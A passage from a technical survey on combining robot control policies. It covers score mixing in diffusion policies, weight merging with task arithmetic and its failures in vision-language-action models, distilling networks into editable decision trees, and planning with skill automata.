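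Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, turn a term of this form into a correction. Their method generates many candidates at once, gives each one a weight, and resamples them according to those weights. For a weighted average, a candidate loses weight as it passes through regions where the two scores disagree. With exact scores and enough candidates, this gives the intended distribution. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (June 2026) shows that plain mixing needs no correction when each condition affects its own separate group of the output's coordinates. An example would be one condition that affects only the arm and another that affects only the gripper. According to *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion* (2026), almost any sampling process has a correction that is practical to compute, so one can look for a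 process that keeps the weights stable.

Skreta's group tested the corrections on images and molecules. The main robot experiments described below use plain mixing, which needs only one candidate at a time.

Even a perfect sampler would not always make the product the right target. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are two conditions, such as a camera image and a touch reading. If they are independent once the action is known, then

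$$p(a \mid c_1, c_2) \;\propto\; \frac{p(a \mid c_1)\,p(a \mid c_2)}{p(a)}$$

Wang and colleagues get the plain product by also assuming that p(a) is uniform, meaning that no action is more likely than another before the robot observes anything. When these assumptions fail, the product can count the same evidence twice. Two copies of a policy that goes left 80% of the time contain no more information than one, but their product goes left 94% of the time. A weighted average of the two stays at 80%, which is one reason to prefer it for two policies that learned the same task.

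In *Factored Diffusion Policies*, Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to fly a simulated racing drone, with track and gate size as two separate conditions. When they mixed the scores for the two conditions, the drone passed 26 of 30 gates on combinations missing from the training data. They then deliberately broke the independence assumption by changing the demonstrations so that the right speed depended on track and gate size jointly. When this dependence was strongest, the drone passed only 11 of the 30 gates using mixed scores. The change did not affect the same network's performance when it received both conditions together.

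### Pooling two policies for one task

Most robot experiments combine two policies that already perform the same task, so they test whether the combination outperforms the better policy, not whether it can do anything new.

PoCo is an early example, which Wang's group tested on tool use. They trained separate policies on simulated data, videos of people, and demonstrations on the real robot, then mixed the scores. Each policy and mixture had 20 trials at reaching a pin with a hammer, with changes to the starting positions, distracting objects or unfamiliar tools and pins:

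| Policy | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Human videos | 3 |
| Real-robot data | 10 |
| Simulated data | 18 |
| Human videos + real-robot data | 13 |
| Simulated data + real-robot data | 20 |

Both mixtures beat the better of their two parts, but only by three trials in one case and two in the other, which could easily be chance. The advantage was clearer over a single larger network trained on simulated and real data together, whose success rate was 75% lower than the mixture's in relative terms. Combining the policies therefore made much better use of the two datasets than pooling them did.

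PoCo can also mix a policy with a hand-written cost, such as a penalty for jerky movement, which is closer to doing two tasks at once. In simulation, the penalty reduced measured jerkiness from 0.027 to 0.016, while success fell slightly, from 70% to 67%. In a third use, PoCo mixes one network's outputs with and without the task name to strengthen the name's effect. This succeeded in 24 of 40 real-world trials with four tools, compared with 21 for the same kind of network given the task name in the ordinary way. Separate policies for each tool did slightly better, with 26.

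PoCo doesn't combine skills in sequence, and with two policies it ran at only 5 Hz. Its authors tuned the mixing weights by hand.

Later work examined the weights more closely. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Composable Diffusion Policy via Inference-Time Distribution-Level Composition*, combined a policy that sees ordinary images with one that sees point clouds, which are sets of 3D positions measured on the surfaces in a scene. They tried nine weights on each of seven simulated tasks:

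| Task | Image policy | Point-cloud policy | Equal mixture | Best mixture | Image weight in best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place an empty cup | 42% | 62% | 84% | 86% | 0.2 or 0.4 |
| Place a shoe | 37% | 36% | 60% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Pick two bottles (hard) | 49% | 64% | 64% | 71% | 0.3 |
| Pick two bottles (easy) | 77% | 36% | 82% | 85% | 0.8 |
| Place two shoes | 8% | 23% | 20% | 20% | 0.4 or 0.5 |
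| Pick an apple from clutter | 5% | 26% | 13% | 25% | 0.1 |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0% | 76% | 12% | 61% | 0.1 |

Mixing helped when both policies succeeded at least about a third of the time. When one was very weak, no mixture beat the better policy alone. In the hammer task, giving the failing image policy a weight of 0.1 cut success from 76% to 61%, and at weights of 0.7 or more the robot never succeeded. A weak policy can lower success this much because its score affects every denoising step.

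General Policy Composition, which Cao and colleagues present in *Compose Your Policies!*, extends this method to flow policies and VLAs and gives a theory of why it works. The theory assumes that there is one correct score, which both policies estimate with some error. Let E_A and E_B be their average squared errors, and let C measure how far the errors point in the same direction. The squared error of the mixture is then

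$$Q(w) = w^2 E_A + (1-w)^2 E_B + 2w(1-w)\,C$$

If E_A is 1, E_B is 2 and the errors are unrelated, so that C is 0, the best weight on A is 2/3. The mixture's error is then 0.67, lower than either policy's. The best mixture can never be worse than the better policy, because w = 1 and w = 0 are among the choices. It is strictly better only if C is smaller than the better policy's error, so two policies that make similar mistakes may gain nothing. This condition is stricter than the one given by Cao and colleagues, who expect a gain unless the two errors are perfectly aligned.

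A second result uses the score error accumulated over all the steps to set an upper limit on the error in the finished action. Mixing can lower this limit, but that doesn't guarantee better actions. Similarly, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, found that averaging the scores of several image-generation models reduced the score error but barely improved the images. Robots could benefit more than image generators, but this has to be established by experiments.

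Cao's group tested five pairs of policies on four standard simulated tasks, with 200 trials per setting. Combining the policies raised average success by 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points over the better policy in each pair. The strongest pair, which included a version of π0, reached 88.9%, compared with 86.4% for the better policy alone. On six two-armed tasks with 100 trials each, a VLA called RDT succeeded 40% of the time and a point-cloud policy 65%, and together they reached 72%. On four real-robot tasks with 20 trials each, the combination gained at most two successes over the better policy. For example, it placed bottles successfully 13 times, compared with 7 and 11 for the separate policies.

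The method chooses a weight by trying values at intervals of 0.1 and keeping the one with the highest success rate, which took about two and a half hours in simulation. Cao and colleagues suggest giving the stronger policy a weight between 0.6 and 0.9, which reduces the search to about an hour, compared with more than five hours for fine-tuning. Running two networks increased the time to generate each action sequence from 0.09 to 0.13 seconds.

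Picking the best weight this way can exaggerate the gain. If nine mixtures all had a true success rate of 65% and each was tested in 100 trials, the best result would average about 72%. That difference is as large as the average gains on the two-armed tasks, so the winning weight should be tested again in new trials. The largest gains are too consistent to be explained this way, though. In the cup task, every image weight from 0.2 to 0.6 gave a success rate of at least 84%, compared with 62% for the better policy alone.

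Cao's group also tried operators meant to express "and" and "or", which recalculate the weights at every denoising step. For one pair of weak policies, the better policy averaged 39% alone, and the combination averaged 41% with a fixed weight, 65% with "and", and 64% with "or". The two operators gave almost the same result despite their different meanings, so the gain may come from changing the weights during sampling and have little to do with logic. These operators don't directly apply to flow policies.

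### Mixing in a policy during reinforcement learning

Ding's group uses the same mixing rule to help a policy improve from rewards. In the first set of experiments, CFG-Policy combines a policy that is learning to earn rewards with a frozen one trained earlier to seek out unfamiliar situations. The mixture collects the training data, and the reward-seeking policy runs alone in the final test. On a simulated running task, this raised the average return of the QVPO method from 11,166 to 12,990, although results varied widely between the five training runs. Returns also rose on the other four tasks.

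These gains show that the mixture collects useful data, but they are little evidence of how well a mixed policy performs a task, because the tests don't run one. Ding's group also tried averaging the two policies' final actions, and the return fell to 4,078 with 20% of the weight on exploration and to 883 with equal weights. This supports the argument against averaging actions, but it doesn't directly compare averaging with running a policy made from mixed scores.

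The second set of experiments does run the mixture. Ding and colleagues froze a pretrained VLA, copied its action expert, and trained the copy with reinforcement learning while mixing its velocities with those of the original. They compared this with applying the same reinforcement learning directly to the VLA, on 64 fixed scenes per task. With π0, the mixture succeeded at adjusting a bottle in 63 scenes, compared with 53 for direct training, and at picking up two bottles in 37, compared with 28. With π0.5, the mixture gained no more than two scenes on any task. The copy was trained as part of the mixture, so these results are not evidence that two independently trained policies combine well.

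*RL²-VLA* (2026) also mixes a frozen VLA's velocities with those of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It draws the mixing weight at random, with an average of 0.5, to make the candidate actions more varied.

### Producing movements that neither policy had

Patil's group tried to create new movements, such as a spiral from one policy that moves in a line and another that moves in a circle. This relies on the mixture's tendency to land between the two policies, which would be dangerous at the obstacle. They compared sets of movements using a distance that covers all the arm's links and is close to zero when two sets match. An equal mixture of the line and circle policies was 0.92 from the line and 0.87 from the circle, so its movements differed from both.

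Getting a *particular* new movement was harder. Patil and colleagues gave the robot a few demonstrations of a target movement and searched for the weights that came closest to it. They compared three options: mixing only the old policies, training a new policy on the demonstrations, and mixing that new policy with the old ones. For a simulated spiral, the distances from the target were:

| Policies used | 5 demonstrations | 15 demonstrations | 40 demonstrations |
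|---|---|---|---|
| Old policies only | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| New policy only | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| New and old policies | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The old policies always performed poorly on their own, partly because the line policy in this test could go in either of two directions. They mainly helped by reducing the number of demonstrations the new policy needed. On a real arm with 15 demonstrations of an S-shaped movement, the distance was 1.70 with the old policies alone, 0.69 with the new one alone and 0.34 with both.

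The drone experiments by Mitra and colleagues also test new behaviour, since each track and gate size appeared in training but some pairs never appeared together. When they mixed the scores of 12 separately trained networks, the drone passed 58 of 74 gates on familiar combinations but only 3 of 30 on new ones. A network without information about the track or gate size also passed 3. Mixing scores within one shared network gave 26, while giving that network both conditions together gave 29. The separate networks differed from the shared one in several ways, including how much data each received, so this experiment can't show which difference caused them to fail.

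## Merging the weights of separately trained policies

Merging the weights of two policies produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than one policy, whereas mixing their outputs requires running both networks at every step. Merging works well for many image classifiers and language models, but with robot policies it has often produced a network that fails every task. Recent papers offer several explanations.

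### Task arithmetic

The standard method is task arithmetic, introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). It starts from one pretrained network with weights θ₀. Fine-tuning on task i changes these to θᵢ, and the difference θᵢ − θ₀ is the task vector, which lists how much each weight changed. The merged network is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

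where λᵢ sets how much of each change to add. Suppose a weight starts at 1.0 and becomes 1.3 in one expert (a policy fine-tuned for one task or group of tasks) and 0.9 in another. Adding both changes in full gives 1.2. Adding half of each gives 1.1, the ordinary average. Unlike a targeted repair, this requires no idea of what the weight does.

Whether the merged network can do both tasks depends on how each change affects the other task's inputs. Consider one layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W. With both changes added in full, its output is

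$$W_0x + \Delta W_A\,x + \Delta W_B\,x$$

On an input from task A, expert A alone would produce the first two terms. The third term is interference, and the merged layer matches expert A only if this term is zero. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) uses the term "weight disentanglement" for the corresponding property of a whole network, and identifies it as necessary for task arithmetic.

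### Why the experts need a shared start

A network with two hidden units can compute f(x) = x as relu(x) − relu(−x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The table gives its weights, those of a second version with the two units swapped, and the average of the two versions:

| Weight | Original | Units swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to unit 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Input to unit 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
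| Unit 1 to output | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 to output | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both versions of the network turn 3 into 3 and −3 into −3. They give the same output for every input, but averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs zero.

Two training runs that start from different random weights can easily learn the same function with their units in different orders. Experts fine-tuned from the same network usually avoid this mismatch because each unit tends to keep its original role. For example, suppose fine-tuning changes the output weights to 1.2 and −1.2 in one expert, which then computes 1.2x, and to 0.8 and −0.8 in another, which computes 0.8x. Averaging their weights gives a network that computes x.

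The simplest merge combines a fine-tuned policy with the pretrained policy it came from. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) uses this to teach a VLA a new task while preserving its general abilities. The merging coefficients can differ for the vision, language and action parts, although merging only the language-model weights is often enough. Merging several experts together is harder because their changes can conflict.

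### Why robot policies are harder to merge

Small errors introduced by merging can do more harm in a robot policy than in an image classifier. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a small change to its scores often makes no difference, and misjudging one picture doesn't affect the next. A robot executes the numbers its policy produces, and each error changes the situation in which it chooses its next action. If a task has five stages and a merged policy completes each one 80% of the time, it finishes the whole task only 33% of the time.

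The parts that produce actions also tend to differ most between experts. *MergeVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared experts built on VLA-Adapter, a small VLA with a separate action expert. The early layers of the action experts were fairly similar, but the last layers differed greatly. VLA-Adapter trains the action expert from scratch, so there is no pretrained θ₀ from which to calculate a task vector, and one can only average the finished weights.

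Fu's group tested merging on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites of ten. They fine-tuned one expert per suite. On their own suites, experts built on VLA-Adapter succeeded 98.5% of the time, and those built on another VLA, OpenVLA, 76.5%. Merging the experts with task arithmetic reduced both success rates to 0%.

### Masks and separate final layers

Fu and colleagues found that the changes in the vision-language model conflicted too. They had fine-tuned it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a compact change to add to them. For each task, they calculated a mask that keeps a merged change τ_merge only if it is close enough to that expert's own change τₘ:

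$$|\tau_m| > \lambda\,|\tau_{\text{merge}} - \tau_m|$$

This λ sets how strict the mask is and is unrelated to the λᵢ of task arithmetic. With λ at 0.6, if an expert raised a weight by 0.3, its mask keeps the merged change if it is between −0.2 and 0.8. Otherwise, the weight returns to its pretrained value. In a merge with TIES, a form of task arithmetic that drops small changes and resolves disagreements over sign, about 75% of the weights passed exactly one task's mask.

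Masks raised the merged OpenVLA policy from 0% to 62.4%. The merged VLA-Adapter policy stayed at 0% with masks alone and reached 23.1% when Fu's group also left the last block of each action expert unmerged. MergeVLA therefore removes the action expert's self-attention layers, through which parts of the planned action influence one another, before training, so that the action expert relies more on the vision-language model. Each task still has its own last block, and a router uses the first observation to choose a mask and a last block.

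The merged policy succeeded 90.2% of the time on LIBERO, compared with 96.7% for the individual experts. Most of the loss was on the suite of long tasks, where success fell from 95.0% to 79.4%. On a real arm, the merged policy and the experts each succeeded in 54 of 60 trials. The main comparisons don't include a policy trained on all the tasks together, so they don't show whether merging is better than pooling the data.

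MergeVLA does more than add weights together. A router picks the task, which determines the weights the robot uses. When Fu's group based the router on a different set of weights, it often picked the wrong task, and success on one suite fell from 98.8% to 0%.

### Keeping the same action interface

In *Train Together or Merge Later?*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the "action interface". This interface includes the layers that convert actions into and out of the network's internal form, and the normalisation that rescales physical commands to a standard range. If one expert's training data contain only slow movements and another's contain fast ones, the same normalised value can correspond to different speeds.

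An expert can adjust its other weights to compensate for a changed interface, but averaging the experts' weights breaks the compensation. Suppose an action is d × h × z, where z is the input, h is a hidden weight and d is an output weight. One expert has d = 1 and h = 1, and the other has d = 2 and h = ½, so both produce z. Averaging gives d = 1.5 and h = 0.75, so the merged policy produces 1.125z. If both experts had the same d, averaging their weights would exactly average their actions.

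Zhang and colleagues propose PolicyWeave, which freezes the base policy's interface and fine-tunes only the hidden layers that generate actions. They trained 18 experts on simulated kitchen tasks, starting from NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. The experts averaged 65.6% success with the interface frozen and 64.1% without freezing it. After merging, freezing made a much larger difference, raising average success across four simple merging methods from 17.0% to 52.8%. This part of PolicyWeave can be used with plain addition because it constrains only the training before the merge.

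In one scene, a robot controlled by averaged experts drifted 54 cm by step 160 when the experts had separate interfaces, but stayed within 0.1 cm of its starting position when they shared one.

The second part of PolicyWeave selects experts for each episode. It measures how strongly each expert's changes respond to the first camera images and the instruction, then uses the best match or, if the ranking is unstable, a weighted merge of several. Zhang's group compared this with fixed merges and joint training, both after imitation and after further reinforcement learning:

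| Policy | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 65.6% | 76.2% |
| Joint training | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Equal average of all experts | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| Best fixed merge (SSR-Merge) | 58.9% | 62.8% |
| PolicyWeave | 64.7% | 74.1% |

PolicyWeave clearly beats joint training here, but it rarely merges weights. It selected a single expert, so that the robot ran only that expert's weights, in 887 of 900 episodes after imitation and 889 of 900 after reinforcement learning. The high scores are therefore mainly evidence that separate training works and that PolicyWeave can recognise the task.

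The fixed merges are a better test of whether many skills fit into one set of weights. SSR-Merge roughly matched joint training, but it needed sample trajectories from each task. The equal average did worse than joint training, and improved by only 2.7 points when reinforcement learning improved the experts by 10.6. The average adds only one eighteenth of each expert's change to the base policy, so part of its 49.6% may come from what the base policy could already do.

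The fixed merges did worse on ten longer LIBERO tasks. With a shared interface, four of these merges completed 14.0% to 28.2% of episodes, compared with 80.8% for the experts and 72.4% for joint training. They often achieved one of a task's two goals but not the other, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

PolicyWeave reached a 75.4% success rate on these tasks and merged several experts in 33 of 500 episodes. It succeeded in 21 of those 33, compared with 12 for always using only the top-ranked expert. This suggests that merging can help when the choice of expert is uncertain, although the sample is small. Always merging the top two experts lowered the overall success rate to 66.2%.

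On a real arm, PolicyWeave succeeded in 54 of 80 trials, while a jointly trained GR00T policy succeeded in 34. The selector ranked the correct expert first every time, so this result is also better evidence for separate training than for merging.

### Storing policies instead of merging them

In *NestedVLA*, Du and Lin (2026) tried to merge three versions of π0.5, each fine-tuned with reinforcement learning for a different simulated benchmark. The separate policies averaged 80.5% success. Averaging their weights reduced this to 14.8%, and the best of eight existing merging methods reached 25.6%. On CALVIN, where the robot must complete five instructions in a row, all four methods that produce one fixed set of weights scored 0%.

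Keeping the action-producing layers separate isn't always enough to prevent failure, because merging the vision-language models can also cause it. When Du and Lin merged only those models and gave each task its own correct action expert, success still fell from 86.5% to 0% on CALVIN and from 66.8% to less than 5% on MetaWorld.

Du and Lin also compared the directions of the task vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In each part of the network, the similarity between any two task vectors was only 0.01 to 0.11, which they describe as weak alignment. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the failure by itself. Perpendicular changes don't cancel, although averaging three of them moves the policy only a third of the way towards each expert.

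NestedVLA keeps the skills separate instead of merging them. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, takes the name of a task and generates the changes to the action expert. NestedVLA stores the largest 10% of the changes to each vision-language model separately, then adds these and the generated changes to the base policy. This averaged 66.7% success with half the storage of three full policies. Most of the remaining loss was on MetaWorld, where success was 37.9%, compared with 72.3% for the original expert. Keeping only the largest 10% of that expert's changes, without the hypernetwork, already lowered success to 48.4%.

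NestedVLA is in effect a compressed library of three policies. Someone has to specify which one to run, and adding another requires retraining the hypernetwork. Its large lead over the merging methods shows the benefit of keeping the policies separate. Du and Lin do not compare it with joint training, so their results do not show whether it is the best way to train one robot for all three benchmarks.

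### Merging first and training afterwards

Comparing task vectors directly ignores the network's inputs. *GeoMerge-OPD* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the response ΔWx that each expert's weight change produces on actual task inputs. The paper studies a simulated humanoid controlled by the VLA Ψ₀. One expert bends down to pick up an object while standing still, and another walks to close a door. After merging, the robot kept walking when it should have stood still to pick up the object.

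On the picking task's inputs, the two experts' responses had a median cosine similarity of −0.73 along the directions that mattered most for picking. If the responses were equally large, averaging them would leave only (1 − 0.73)/2, or about 14%, of the picking expert's intended change along its own direction. The responses were also concentrated, with the five strongest directions accounting for 78% of the picking expert's response and 93% of the door expert's. (These percentages refer to squared size.)

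Yang's group added a penalty to each expert's fine-tuning to spread its response more evenly:

$$R = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert M^{\top}M - I\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of M are the layer's responses to the r strongest input directions, each scaled by its direction's strength. The penalty is zero when these responses all have size 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The penalty reduced the opposition from −0.73 to −0.31 and cut the unwanted walking commands by more than 90%. After these two experts were merged, picking succeeded in 3 of 10 trials, up from 0.

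The penalty doesn't guarantee that experts are compatible. Yang and colleagues give the example of two experts whose changes are the identity matrix I and −I. Both have a penalty of zero, but their changes cancel completely.

GeoMerge-OPD therefore continues training after the merge, using a process called on-policy distillation. The merged policy acts in the simulator, and the expert for the current task provides the velocity it would have predicted for the same observation and half-finished action. Training then moves the merged policy's prediction towards the expert's. The humanoid had ten trials on each of three tasks:

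| Policy | Bend and pick | Close door | Open oven | Total of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experts | 9 | 10 | 10 | 29 |
| Merge of ordinary experts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge of experts trained with the penalty | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Joint training from the base policy | 0 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Joint training from the penalised merge | 5 | 9 | 8 | 22 |
| GeoMerge-OPD | 8 | 10 | 8 | 26 |

The merges in the table use RegMean++, which needs sample inputs from each task. Even with the penalty, merging alone did slightly worse than joint training, and the final score required 6,000 further simulated episodes. But starting from this merge helped the distillation, which succeeded in only 9 of 30 trials when it started from the base policy and 7 of 30 from a merge of ordinary experts. Across three repeats of the last training stage, GeoMerge-OPD averaged 85.6% and joint training from the same merge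 averaged 67.8%, so the advantage did not come from a single lucky run.

On LIBERO, the merge alone reached 73.2% success, and distillation raised this to 97.1%. Joint training reached 96.2% and the experts 99.5%, so merging and distillation could improve only slightly on joint training. On a real humanoid, GeoMerge-OPD succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the separate experts in 18. Both real tasks involved standing still, which avoided the conflict with walking that caused the failure in simulation.

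### Keeping old skills is not the same as combining them

Nearly all these scores measure retention, meaning whether one system can still perform the tasks its separate experts learned. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) also evaluates task-vector addition in image and language models by average accuracy on the original tasks. The ten longer LIBERO tasks don't test new combinations either, because each expert trained on all the stages of its task.

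A test of whether a policy can combine what it has learned must use combinations left out of training. The drone experiments did this with some pairs of track and gate size, and *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) does it with pairs of robots and tasks. Fu's group came close in one experiment, which merged experts for three different robots that had each learned a different task. The merged policy averaged 70.7%, compared with 76.0% for the experts, but this covers only the three robot-task pairs used in training. The group would also have needed to test the other six pairs, such as the second robot doing the first robot's task.

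There is little reason to expect these new pairs to work automatically. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) defines a skill as an operation applied to a particular object, such as picking up a cup. The same skill may need different movements in different scenes, so demonstrations of each skill don't directly specify the movements for a new combination, and adding task vectors doesn't supply that information.

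The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested policies on LIBERO-PRO, which contains altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. When the task itself changed, ordinary experts succeeded 5.7% of the time and fixed merges of the penalised experts succeeded 14.3% to 20.0% of the time. Joint training from the base policy reached 42.0%, and GeoMerge-OPD reached 46.7%. This is only indirect evidence of combination, because an altered task doesn't necessarily require skills from different experts. Most of the improvement also came from training on several tasks, not from adding weights.

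## Policies written as rules, automata and code

A merged network is as hard to read as the networks that went into it. If the policy is a decision tree, an automaton or a program, people can sometimes find the faulty rule by reading it and then rewrite it. People obtain such policies by copying a trained network, by learning rules from demonstrations, or by having a language model write code. (Language models can also write rules straight into a network's weights, but here the rules themselves are the policy.)

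### Copying a network into a decision tree

To copy a network, one can record what it does in many states and fit a tree to the records. The fitting procedure picks the yes-or-no question that best separates the actions, splits the records by the answer, and does the same again within each group. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where p_k is the share of the group's records that have action k. If the network moved left in 50 of 100 recorded states and right in the other 50, the impurity is 0.5. A question that splits these into one group with 40 lefts and 10 rights and another with 10 lefts and 40 rights lowers it to 0.32. The procedure takes the best question at each point without looking ahead, so the finished tree may not be the best one of its size.

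When a tree is fitted only to the network's own episodes, its occasional mistakes take it into states that the network never visited, and the records contain no correct action for those states. INTERPRETER, which Kohler and colleagues built in 2024, addresses this with an older method, DAgger. It repeatedly runs the current tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to all the records so far. INTERPRETER fits ten trees, collecting 10,000 steps for each, then keeps the one that scores best and converts it into Python if-statements.

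A decision tree's tests can compare two quantities. If the gripper and the bowl can each be in any of a dozen positions, the single test "is the gripper's position minus the bowl's less than zero?" determines the direction. A tree that tests one number at a time would need separate tests for different bowl positions. On the Atari games, trees without such comparisons never came close to the network's score.

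With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's trees matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games. They failed to control two simulated legged robots, Walker2d and Hopper. The Atari tasks were also easier than a robot's, because the trees received every object's coordinates from the game's memory and did not have to identify objects in images.

### Editing the Atari trees

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are 99.9% correlated. A network can therefore learn to track the opponent instead of the ball without this showing in its training score. It was visible in the tree, where one of the six conditions used the opponent's position. Kohler's group replaced that variable with the ball's position. The edited program did as well as before in the normal game, and it kept its performance in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the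 ball. The second result makes the edit convincing, because performance in the normal game doesn't show whether a policy relies on the ball or the opponent.

The edit to Seaquest, a submarine game, was cruder. Players are supposed to rescue divers, according to the game's manual, but the reward comes from destroying enemies, so neither the network nor its tree brought divers to the surface. Kohler's group added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up whenever a diver's horizontal coordinate is above zero. The share of games with at least one diver rescued rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. This figure doesn't measure points, which may well have fallen. The new line takes priority over every other rule, so when its condition holds, the submarine goes up even if a shark is in the way.

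Tennis needed another remedy, because no tree with up to 64 nodes matched the network. Kohler and colleagues fitted one 32-node tree for when the player is on the upper side of the net and one for the lower side, then wrote a rule that picks between them. The pair did better than a single tree with either 32 or 64 nodes. This is a composition as well as an edit, and it works because only one tree is ever in charge. (Two readable programs that give different actions in the same state do not combine so easily.)

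### The tree is not the network

Anyone who edits the tree has to run the tree, because the network still has its fault. The copy may also behave quite differently from the original. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, applied Kohler's method to ten networks and allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves, which are the end points that name an action. Five of the average rewards were:

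| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swim | 355 | 355 |
| Land a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Run (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walk on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The walking tree lost more than half of its network's reward, while the landing tree scored higher than its network, perhaps because the network had overfitted. A tree is therefore weak evidence of why its network acts as it does. This would be true even if their scores were equal, because two policies can earn the same reward with different actions.

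Size is the other difficulty. A tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 questions, which is far too many to keep in mind. Ringer and Tokic compared three ways of pruning such trees. The one that did best in most tasks counts how often the policy visits each part of the tree, removes the least-visited parts in batches, and runs the policy again. If the reward falls too far, it halves the batch and tries again until it has isolated the parts that matter. A step passes if the reward is at least

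$$R_{\min} = \min\big(\max(R_{\text{prev}} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{base}} - \Delta\big)$$

Here R_prev is the reward before the step, R_base is the reward of the unpruned tree, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, and Φ is the lowest reward allowed at any step. Suppose R_base is 100, Δ is 5 and Φ is 80. The first pruned tree must score at least 95. If it scores 96, the next must score at least 91, and small losses can add up until the reward reaches 80. The outer minimum keeps a lucky score from raising the threshold above 95, even if a pruned tree scores 110.

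Ringer and Tokic call this a non-inferiority test. In statistics, such a test normally checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than some margin, allowing for chance. Their rule only compares an average with a floor, and the averages are noisy. In one version of the landing task, the reward averaged 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32 leaves, and the spread around these averages ranged from 91 to 164.

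Average reward is also a poor measure of how a policy handles rare situations. If one branch stops a gripper from closing when someone's hand is in the way, and a hand is in the way once in 10,000 episodes, pruning will probably remove the branch without visibly lowering the average. Ringer and Tokic's procedure records every accepted change, so a person could at least check what it deleted.

They did not test whether people understand the smaller trees better. Kohler's group did ask 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies, who rated INTERPRETER's easier to interpret and trust than those of three other methods. But the Pong program has only a handful of conditions, so the result is weak evidence about trees with hundreds.

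### Changing the order of learned skills

These trees choose one small movement at a time. An automaton works at a higher level, tracking a task's progress and which events advance it, while separate skills carry out the movements. *Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans from Demonstrations* (Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2020) learned such automata from demonstrations.

One of Araki and colleagues' tasks is packing a lunch: pick up a sandwich or a hamburger and pack it, then pick up a banana and pack that. The automaton has a state for each stage and an arrow for each event that leads from one stage to the next. A planner takes the automaton as an input and works out what the robot should do, so changing an arrow changes the behaviour predictably. If someone deletes the arrow for picking up the hamburger, the planner gains nothing by reaching for it and uses the sandwich.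 A user can correct learned behaviour in this way or adapt it to a similar task without further training. Araki's group also ran the method on a real mobile arm. (*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) continues this line of work by learning symbolic structure from recordings of what a robot sees and does.)

The following year, Araki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Logical Options Framework*, started from task rules written in formal logic, which software converts into an automaton. The robot learns one skill for each subgoal, and the planner then chooses among the skills. Leaving out chance events and discounting, the value of running skill o from position s at stage f is

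$$Q(f,s,o) = R_F(f)\,R_o(s) + V(f',s_o)$$

R_o(s) is the total reward collected while the skill runs, which is negative if every step has a negative reward. R_F(f) is a weight for the stage. The skill ends at position s_o and moves the task to stage f′, and V is the value of the best choice from there.

Araki and colleagues use the example of a parent who has to buy groceries, pick up a child and go home. Suppose the shop is 4 minutes away and the school 6, the drive between them takes 5, and home is 2 minutes from the shop and 3 from the school. With all weights equal to 1, going to the shop first has a value of −12 and going to the school first −13, so the planner chooses to go to the shop first. If a new rule requires picking up the child first, the planner returns the 13-minute route using the same three driving skills. If the other parent calls to say they will pick up the child, the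 automaton skips that stage.

Adapting to new task rules required 10 to 50 more planning steps and no new experience. Prohibitions such as "never drive into the lake" are harder to change because they are included as costs while the robot learns each skill, so adding one would generally mean retraining the skills. The framework guarantees that the plan satisfies the rules only if every skill always reaches its subgoal.

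### When one skill cannot start where another ends

In the Logical Options Framework, Araki and colleagues assume that every skill can start in any state. They also tie each subgoal to a single state, so the planner knows exactly where each skill will end. A car parked outside a school comes close to meeting both assumptions, but a robot arm usually does not. "Holding the cube" covers many states, and a placing skill trained with the cube held squarely may drop one held by a corner.

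This hand-over is the main point at which sequences of skills fail. The success rate of two skills in a row is

$$P = P_1 \times \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[P_2(s)\big]$$

where s is drawn from the states in which the first skill ends after succeeding. Suppose picking up the cube works 95% of the time, and so does placing it when the grip is square. Multiplying the two gives 90%. But if only 60% of the successful grips are square, and placing works 10% of the time with the others, the true figure is 0.95 × (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1), or 58%. Testing each skill separately would not reveal the problem.

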